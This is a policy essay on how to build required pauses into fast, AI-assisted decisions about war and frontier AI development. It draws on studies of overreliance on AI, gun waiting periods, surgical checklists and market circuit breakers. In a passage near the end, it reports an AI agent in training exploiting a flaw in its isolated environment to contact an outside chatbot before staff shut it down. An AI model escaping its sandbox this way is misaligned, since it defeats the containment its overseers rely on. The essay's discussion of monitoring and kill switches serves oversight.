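People can sit through a pause without thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate waiting from thinking by asking 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI, and some had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. For everyone else, the chatbot at first only coached. One group could have it write text once their essay contained a position and an argument for it. Each person in another group was matched with someone in that group and could have the chatbot write text after the same delay, whatever they had written by then.

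Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without any help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it did not support.

| Average result | Text from the start | Unlocked by thinking | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay matching chatbot text | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
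| Flawed passages correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who unlocked the feature by thinking made more requests than the clock group (p = 0.005) and judged the passages about three minutes faster (p = 0.039). They were not significantly more accurate and used no less of the chatbot's text, so most of the fall in copied text seems to come from the delay, regardless of how it ended.

Su and colleagues recruited the clock group later and separately, which weakens the comparison. A third of the group's 94 members also never got the feature before handing in their essays, 14 of them because of a fault in the timer. Not having the feature would by itself reduce how much AI text the group used.

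Of the 60 members of the clock group for whom the feature unlocked, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument by that point, including 16 who had written nothing. Some of them may have been reading. Still, if a rule specifies only a number of hours, a cabinet can comply without discussing the decision.

Nobody has shown that asking for a written view first leads to better decisions. Overall accuracy on the passages was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, including the group without AI. The remedy still seems sensible, and it fits the earlier finding that time helps most when people begin without the AI.

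### Forcing steps that failed

The clearest failure is in psychiatry. Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing steps on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that none of the steps reduced the effect of the AI's bias, and that the failure was greatest among people with a low need for cognition.

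An earlier experiment suggests changing the form of the AI's advice instead. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged facts about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This change worked and the extra effort tested in the other experiment did not, but neither experiment compared the two methods directly.

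A likely reason is that extra thought helps only if the person can detect the mistake from the case in front of them. A single recommendation to call the police can look reasonable, and the bias shows only over many cases. A president facing one crisis is in the same position, because a bias towards force in the software would look like a judgement about that crisis. Pausing would not reveal the bias, so someone would have to have tested the system on many crises beforehand.

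Requiring people to respond to a warning in writing may also add nothing to its effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance towards a lower-rated hotel. Without protection, people followed the steering 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 54%. People who also had to write a response to the warning followed the steering 63% of the time, which was not clearly different from either result. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

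The wording of the question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task, which is closer to reviewing a course of action than picking an answer is. Asking what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking how the result would change if a key step were different reduced it less, although users found that question more helpful. Asking both questions had no extra benefit and may have done harm. For the warehouse strike, this would favour asking "What does this plan assume about who is in the building?" over a long form.

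Tests without AI have also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases after training in bias and how to counter it, but medical students who learned forcing strategies made as many errors as before.

### Waiting to buy a gun

Several American states make people wait days between buying a handgun and collecting it. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared states as they adopted and dropped such laws between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

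The finding on suicide has held up better than the finding on homicide. The economist Griffin Edwards and colleagues reported in 2018 that delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides and no clear effect on homicide. Christoph Koenig and David Schindler studied a sudden rise in demand for guns that began in late 2012, and estimated that delays reduced homicides by about 2% in the states that had them. Murder rates fell across the country in the 1990s for many reasons and at different speeds, so estimates of the effect on homicide depend heavily on which states and years researchers compare, and a fall of 17% looks too high.

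A delay works mainly by giving an impulse time to fade. Rage or despair often passes within days, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. A short delay can therefore save a life rather than merely postpone a death, even if the buyer reasons no better and learns nothing new.

The end of the federal Brady Act's waiting period for gun purchases closely resembles what AI does to staff work, because faster information removed a delay that had also given people time to cool down. From 1994 the act imposed a five-day wait in states without their own system of checks, so that police had time to check the buyer. The law let the wait lapse in November 1998, when a computer system could do the check almost instantly. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook found in 2000 that the act had no clear effect on homicide or on suicide overall, but that gun suicides among people aged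 55 and over had fallen, especially where the law brought in a wait as well as a check. If the wait caused that fall, replacing it with a faster check gave up some of the protection.

Leaders have impulses too, especially in the first hours after an attack on their country, and a night's delay may be enough to weaken one. Kennedy leaned towards bombing on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis and had moved away from it by the third. But a president who has promised retaliation on television cannot drop the idea as easily as a gun buyer, who acts alone and doesn't have to explain the change to anyone. The pause therefore has to begin before the promise. Cooling down also doesn't change an aim that leaders have held for a year, as with the invasion of Iraq.

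### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the team to stop three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Someone reads the items aloud. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm who the patient is and which operation they need, and say what might go wrong.

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported results from a surgical safety checklist introduced at eight hospitals around the world, with about 3,700 patients before the checklist and 4,000 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Some of the benefit probably came from remembering routine steps, since the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. The study had no separate comparison group, so other improvements over the same months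 could account for part of the change.

Ontario then introduced the checklist in nearly all its hospitals. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. The study is large enough to rule out a fall in deaths close to half in Ontario, but not a fall of up to a fifth.

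Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less to gain. In the four hospitals from rich countries in the 2009 study, deaths had fallen only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance. The other common explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a completed form is poor evidence that a team did the checks. When Stephanie Russ and colleagues watched operations at five English hospitals, teams failed to pause or concentrate on the checks more than 70% of the time, and someone was missing more than 40% of the time.

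Later studies suggest that the checklist works when staff take it seriously. In a Norwegian trial that introduced it to surgical departments in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at 14 hospitals that completed a training programme and rose slightly at the others. Those 14 had volunteered, so they may have been improving anyway.

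Mandatory pauses and checks are useful when they get someone to object. A junior nurse who has just introduced herself and been asked about problems by the surgeon has an opening to say that this is the wrong knee. Presidential advisers need the same opening. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials had months to object but kept quiet. Requiring the president to ask each adviser in turn what could be wrong with the plan would take perhaps twenty minutes, and it may help more than an extra week in which nobody speaks up.

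Checks are more likely to become box-ticking for people who approve decisions all day. *Who Does What?* cites earlier work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse and doctors grew numb to alerts. Officers reviewing hundreds of targets face the same risk, and commanders before the Minab strike reportedly bypassed the warnings on old files. A president might use a checklist for nuclear or military strikes only a few times in a term, so it would not become a habit, but the president would need to rehearse to use it well.

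### Halting the stock market

If the main index of American shares falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop all trading in shares for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. Regulators introduced these "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987. The halts are meant to give traders time to find out why prices are falling, and buyers time to notice that shares are cheap.

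The best evidence for a mandatory halt comes from 6 May 2010, when automated selling made share prices and the price of an important futures contract plunge. The Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the regulators' report, its price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Most of the buyers were also computers, and five seconds was long enough for them to return. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept collapsing for several more minutes.

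Longer halts have a more doubtful record. In 1994, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin found that after halts in single shares on the New York Stock Exchange, prices swung at least 50% more on the next full day of trading than after comparable moments without a halt. Exchanges halt a share when something unusual is happening, so the news itself may explain some of the difference. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% rule stopped the whole market four times. On three of those days, shares ended lower than when the halt began. These falls don't mean the halts failed, because the news was very bad and a pause should not hide it.

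China had a worse experience with the rule it introduced on 4 January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators dropped the rule that night. In a model since developed by Hui Chen and colleagues, investors who fear being locked in sell as prices near the limit, which drives prices to the limit sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. American exchanges reviewed their March 2020 halts and found no sign of it, perhaps because their limit is further from ordinary price movements.

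Leaders could also face a magnet effect. If a government must wait three days after formally declaring a crisis, advisers who want a strike have a reason to press for it before the declaration, and an adversary who knows the rule has a reason to act before then too. A pause required for a type of choice, such as any first use of force, gives people less reason to rush than one that starts when events pass a certain level.

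Waiting for information is more useful to a leader than to a trader, because a reply from the other government may decide the matter, while traders seldom learn what a company is worth during a 15-minute trading halt. But a halt stops all buyers and sellers at once, so nobody loses by obeying it. A government that pauses has no such protection unless its rival has promised to wait too.

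## Decision procedures that combine fast analysis with a required pause

Most rules about AI and irreversible choices require a person to approve the choice, but few require that person to spend any time on it. This mattered less when staff work was slow. When planners needed two days to prepare a strike, the decision took at least two days, even if the rule required only human approval. If the plan is ready in an hour, a president can follow the same rule and approve the strike within the hour.

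### Rules for nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and neither country can check what software the other gives its leaders. It also sets no minimum time for the decision, so a president who spent four minutes on an options paper written by AI and then ordered a launch would still be acting consistently with it.

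American law has the same gap. The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This covers the steps after the president decides, when officers authenticate the order and launch the weapons, but not how the president reaches the decision. A president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and no statute sets a minimum time for thinking about it. The time limits in the War Powers Resolution of 1973 start only once forces are in action. The president must then report to Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves, end the operation within 60 to 90 days.

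Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a bill, not yet passed, that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. Congress would have to debate and vote, which would create a long pause even though the bill sets no number of days. The bill would not restrict retaliation, for which a president might have only minutes.

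In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published policy options that would deny AI any authority to launch nuclear weapons, confine decision support systems to narrow roles, and keep records of who was responsible for what. The Federation also objects to designs that shorten deliberation, which is the closest it comes to protecting time for judgement. But it proposes no minimum number of hours, so a government could buy software that meets the standard and still allow rushed decisions.

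### Rules for AI developers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of its most advanced) to help build later ones. The pause is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can follow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR had found earlier that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

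*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the law should require every developer to adopt a wait like this one, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The legal waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what Amodei, its chief executive, recommends. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another and satisfy investors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

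Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, forecasts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research automation by about two months and office automation by three and a half to five months. The office delay is probably longer because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. These figures are the middle of very wide ranges.

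Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much one company or country can do alone. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, and hopes that if one company adopts good practices, others will follow. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Both could be right about different lengths of pause, because a company can wait two weeks on its own but needs its rivals to wait too if the pause is to last two years.

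People also have to use the pause well. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing down and includes a warning to use the time gained wisely. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number does not show how serious those issues were, but it does show that staff used the delay to look for problems.

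OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review, rather than wait a fixed time, before it moves to the next stage. Moving to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI may stop training a model or decline to release it if the evidence is insufficient.

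OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out a goal of requiring a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, before the company continues any major training run of a certain type. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. Reviewing one could take a month or an afternoon. If AI both drafts and checks the safety case, staff might finish the review before anyone has had time to doubt it. Requiring both the argument and a waiting period therefore works better than requiring only one of them.

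| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | None |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Human action to carry out a nuclear order | None |
| Options from the Federation of American Scientists | No AI launch authority, narrow roles for AI advice | None |
| OpenAI's reviews | A safety review before each stage | Depends on the review |
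| Anthropic's wait | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same for all developers | 60 to 90 days |

### Sorting choices before a crisis

None of these rules covers how a leader should use AI during a pause, but they contain many of the parts of a procedure that would. In the warehouse strike example, the report reaches the president at eight on Monday morning, and the missiles may leave on Wednesday. With AI, the staff can have an options paper ready by noon on Monday.

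Long before that Monday, in calm conditions, officials list the choices that always require a pause because no one could undo them. The list includes the first use of force against another country and the release of a model's weights. It leaves out moving a ship or suspending customers' access to a model, since both can be reversed. The president then doesn't have to argue on Monday about whether the strike is serious enough to require a pause.

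People who want to avoid the pause can split a large choice into small ones. The defence minister might ask for a drone flight over the warehouse, then for jamming of the neighbour's radar to protect the drone, then for a small team on the ground to mark the building. None of these is an air strike, but once the team has crossed the border, the president may have to rescue it. When a company divides one deal into several steps to save tax, American tax courts may tax the steps as one deal. A government could likewise treat a step as part of the largest action it prepares for, and require the same pause, if stopping after that step would be hard. The drone could then fly immediately, but the jamming and the ground team would have to wait.

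The same trick could defeat a waiting period for AI models. Amodei's proposed law would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make ten upgrades, none of them significant on its own, and never wait. In his forecast for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. A regulator could prevent much of this evasion by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait, instead of with the previous version.

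Software can also move towards more dangerous uses in small steps. A tool that a ministry bought to sort satellite images may start ranking targets after one update and recommending strikes after another. The Federation of American Scientists suggests "firebreaks", which would require new tests, review and permission before a support tool is used for a riskier task.

### A written view before the advice

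At 8:30 the president and the senior ministers see the photographs and the intercepted calls, but no recommendation. Each then spends 20 minutes writing down what they think is happening, what they would do, how sure they are, and what fact would change their mind. No one may read the options paper or ask the software what to do until an official has collected the notes.

This procedure cannot keep AI out entirely, because software probably picked the photographs. It has to separate evidence from advice instead. A minister who has seen only evidence still has their own view to compare with the paper. In the experiments on waiting and essay-writing, people who started without AI made better use of extra time.

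Ministers could comply without thinking. Some will write what they expect the president to want, and others will be vague in case investigators later read the notes. They are more likely to be frank if they write separately, before the president speaks, and if the notes stay sealed for some years. A few might ask a chatbot to write the note, which is harder if they have to write by hand in a room without phones.

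Writing a view down can also make people cling to it, as hurried people in several experiments clung to their first answers. This is why they also write a line about what would change their mind. If the defence minister wrote on Monday that an offer to remove the missiles would make a strike unnecessary, colleagues can point to that line when the offer arrives.

### Holding actions at once

The pause applies only to the strike. The president can immediately move anti-missile batteries to the border towns, open shelters, put more drones over the warehouse and send a warning through the friendly embassy. These holding actions make waiting safer.

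Measures that reduce the loss from waiting, such as batteries and shelters, are also the best answer to a rival who does not wait. In the earlier example of a fast neighbour, striking at once was worth 50 and waiting was worth 36. If the batteries and shelters halved what the president lost by waiting, from 60 to 30, waiting would be worth 63. The president should then wait if the measures cost less than 13.

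Some holding actions are easy to reverse but still dangerous. The president could order bombs loaded onto aircraft and have them removed the next day, but the neighbour might see the loading and fire first. In 1914, Russia's generals regarded mobilisation as preparation, but Germany treated it as a reason for war. Officials therefore need to consider how a frightened opponent would interpret a holding action before they approve it. Kennedy's blockade only partly passed this test because it risked a clash at sea, but it gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships round.

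A recent failure at OpenAI shows why stopping something should take less time than starting it. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has since built a control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff can restart a training job they stopped by mistake, so they gain little by deliberating first.

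### Freezing the paper

At two on Monday afternoon, officials freeze the options paper, give it a version number, and send it to everyone who may object. They then start a 24-hour pause, so the strike cannot happen before two on Tuesday afternoon.

A 24-hour pause allows time for a night's sleep and a reply from the embassy, and it ends before the missiles are expected to leave, but no experiment shows that 24 hours is the right length. If the clock started when the report arrived at eight in the morning, the planners could keep changing the plan until the last hour, leaving little time to consider the final version.

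The planners will still want to change the plan. Dropping a target or choosing a smaller bomb need not restart the pause, because nobody benefits from delaying a change that reduces harm. Adding a target, a larger weapon or a new aim should restart it. New facts go into a separate log, so that readers can see what has arrived since Monday. Someone other than the planners should decide whether a change restarts the pause.

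### A day that nobody used

The cryptocurrency project Beanstalk had a required delay in April 2022 and lost its funds anyway. Beanstalk kept its rules in software, and depositors could vote to change them. A vote normally lasted about a week, but an emergency proposal could take effect one day after submission if it had two-thirds of the votes.

On 16 April an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's funds, and another that would donate money to Ukraine. Both were public for a day, and nobody stopped the malicious one. The next day, in a single transaction that took seconds, the attacker borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

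The one-day delay failed mainly because it came before the vote. The proposal had almost no support until the last few seconds, so depositors had little reason to read it. If the delay had come between the vote and the transfer of money, everyone would have seen that a stranger had suddenly acquired control. That form of the attack would probably have been impossible, because the attacker had to repay the loan within the same transaction.

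Nobody was responsible for reading new proposals either, so each depositor could assume that others were checking them, much as a minister may assume that the lawyers have read the annex. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, its organisers had replaced the automatic votes with a small group who had to sign each change.

For the warehouse strike, this means the frozen paper should name the option the president is leaning towards. People then know which plan to criticize and that it may really happen. A formal vote on Monday would make that even clearer, but officials in the European Leadership Network's workshop thought that groups find it hard to reopen a question after a provisional agreement. Naming a leading option without approving it is a reasonable compromise. The officials who run the procedure should also assign each part of the paper to a named person, who must report on it by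 Tuesday.

### Using AI against the plan

During the pause, AI can do much of the searching that used to happen by accident because staff work was slow. Overnight, one team has a model compare every building near the warehouse with the newest images, maps and notes in any government database. Another team asks the model what the plan assumes about the neighbour's ruler and which intercepted calls contradict those assumptions. Both teams ask each question many times and note where the answers differ. By six in the morning, the model has matched an address in the education ministry's files to the building across the road, which reopened as a school last month.

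The reviewers should use a model from a different company than the one that helped write the paper, though two models trained on similar data can still miss the same things. People therefore need to search separately, and comparing their findings with the software's gives a rough idea of how much both have missed.

Suppose the software finds 12 flaws and a human team finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The human team found half of the software's 12, so if the two searched independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs are left in a program. The estimate is too low if both lists contain mostly obvious flaws, which is likely, so the president should read it as "at least four".

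AI could also produce hundreds of trivial objections that hide the useful one. The reviewers might pass on only the five most serious, each with a link to a photograph or document that a minister can open, and require a named planner to answer each in writing. The planners should not choose the five or write the instructions for the model that looks for objections, because they could limit it to trivial ones by telling it to "suggest minor improvements".

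Governments can test these procedures before they need them. In an exercise, the organisers could hide ten errors in an options paper and count how many the reviewers find. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI together under realistic conditions, because a model that does well alone may still mislead the people using it. If reviewers regularly miss errors such as an old address or a route along a closed road, the government learns that a longer pause or a better tool is worthwhile.

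### Someone who can stop it

On Tuesday morning, a government lawyer who did not help plan the strike must approve it before it can go ahead. The lawyer reads the overnight report and refuses, because the bomb would fall at 2:30 p.m., when children would be in the school.

An incident aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962 may show the value of such a power. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force the submarine to surface, and its captain did not know whether war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain ordered a nuclear torpedo prepared, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling with the crew, helped talk him out of using it. Other veterans doubt parts of this story. If it is broadly true, the check worked within minutes because someone of equal rank was present and willing to disagree.

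An adviser has much less influence if the leader can ignore their objection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top executives can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can make their case and may gain a powerful ally on the board, but they cannot stop a release.

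An absolute veto is dangerous because a single lawyer could be wrong, or an enemy could bribe or threaten them, and an elected president will not let an official overrule them indefinitely. The lawyer's refusal could instead block the strike for another 24 hours and send the question to the whole cabinet, with the reasons in writing. The president should not be able to dismiss the lawyer during that time.

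A more common failure is that someone signs the paper without reading it. Instead of asking for a signature, officials could have the lawyer briefly tell the cabinet the plan's weakest assumption and the date of the newest evidence about each building. Software could write this statement, but a lawyer who had only read it aloud would struggle to answer the president's first question. Officers who approve hundreds of targets, as in the Iran war, wouldn't have time to do this for every target, but they could do it for those with out-of-date files.

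At two on Tuesday the president and ministers meet and reread their Monday notes before anyone speaks. The embassy has passed on a reply in which the neighbour offers to move the missiles 100 kilometres back from the border by Thursday. The planners have prepared a version of the strike for three in the morning, when the school is empty. The president may accept the offer, or may distrust it and order the strike for that night. Either way, the cabinet knows two things it did not know at noon on Monday, and the decision has taken 30 hours instead of the two days unaided staff work used to take.

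### When an emergency justifies skipping the pause

Now suppose that at ten on Monday night, drones show crews fuelling the missiles. The pause has 16 hours left, but the missiles could be in the air within an hour. If the rule allowed no exceptions, following it would mean letting people die, and a president would break it anyway.

Compound, another cryptocurrency project, required about seven days for any change to its software, with no exception for emergencies. In September 2021 a faulty update started paying users far too much, and the project kept losing tens of millions of dollars while the correction waited. Beanstalk made the opposite mistake by opening its emergency route to any proposal with enough votes, whether or not there was an emergency, and the attacker used it to drain the project's funds.

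Skipping the pause is justified only when waiting would cause irreversible harm, that harm is likely to come before the pause ends, and no holding action would prevent it. If the missiles are being fuelled but the anti-missile batteries can probably shoot them down, the president has a hard choice about how far to trust the batteries. If the crews are only moving the missiles onto lorries, there is not yet an emergency that justifies skipping the pause.

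Leaders in a hurry will tend to believe that the conditions for an emergency are met, so the evidence needs a separate check. The 1979 false alarm at NORAD reached several command posts from one faulty feed. Before anyone declares an emergency, two officials should confirm that at least two sources support it and that the sources do not depend on the same sensor or software. In the warehouse case, the two sources could be the drone's pictures and an intercepted order to the crews. An AI system might raise the alarm first, but it should not be able to declare the emergency, because a single error would then remove the pause when people most needed it.

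The exception to the pause should cover only what the danger requires. Fuelled missiles may justify bombing the launchers that night, but not the larger plan, which would also destroy the neighbour's airfields and defence ministry. That plan must still wait until the pause ends. The permission should also expire after a few hours, so that nobody can use the emergency to justify an attack days later.

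American surveillance law offers a useful model for reviewing emergency decisions afterward. The government normally needs a secret court's approval to wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the wiretap at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it heard. A court cannot undo a bombing, so the penalty would have to fall on the people who declared the emergency. The law could require them to explain their decision to a legislative committee within a week and show it the original evidence and the notes that ministers wrote before the briefing.

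Exceptions can also become routine. American merger law requires companies to notify the government of most large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days. The companies can ask the government to end the wait early, and for many years it granted most requests. Ending the wait early did little harm, because most mergers raise no concern and the officials who made the decision had nothing to gain from the deal. A president who could waive the pause alone would be like a company that approves its own merger. The second official should therefore have to agree to any waiver, and the government should publish the number of waivers granted, years later if necessary.

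If leaders waive the pause in half of all cases, either it is too long or they have stopped taking it seriously. Officials could shorten it for choices that are often urgent, such as strikes on mobile launchers, and keep the full pause for those that seldom are. Hardly any emergency would justify skipping the pause before releasing a model's weights, for instance. If defenders urgently needed the model to repair a dangerous security flaw, the developer could give them access through its own servers that afternoon and withdraw it later.
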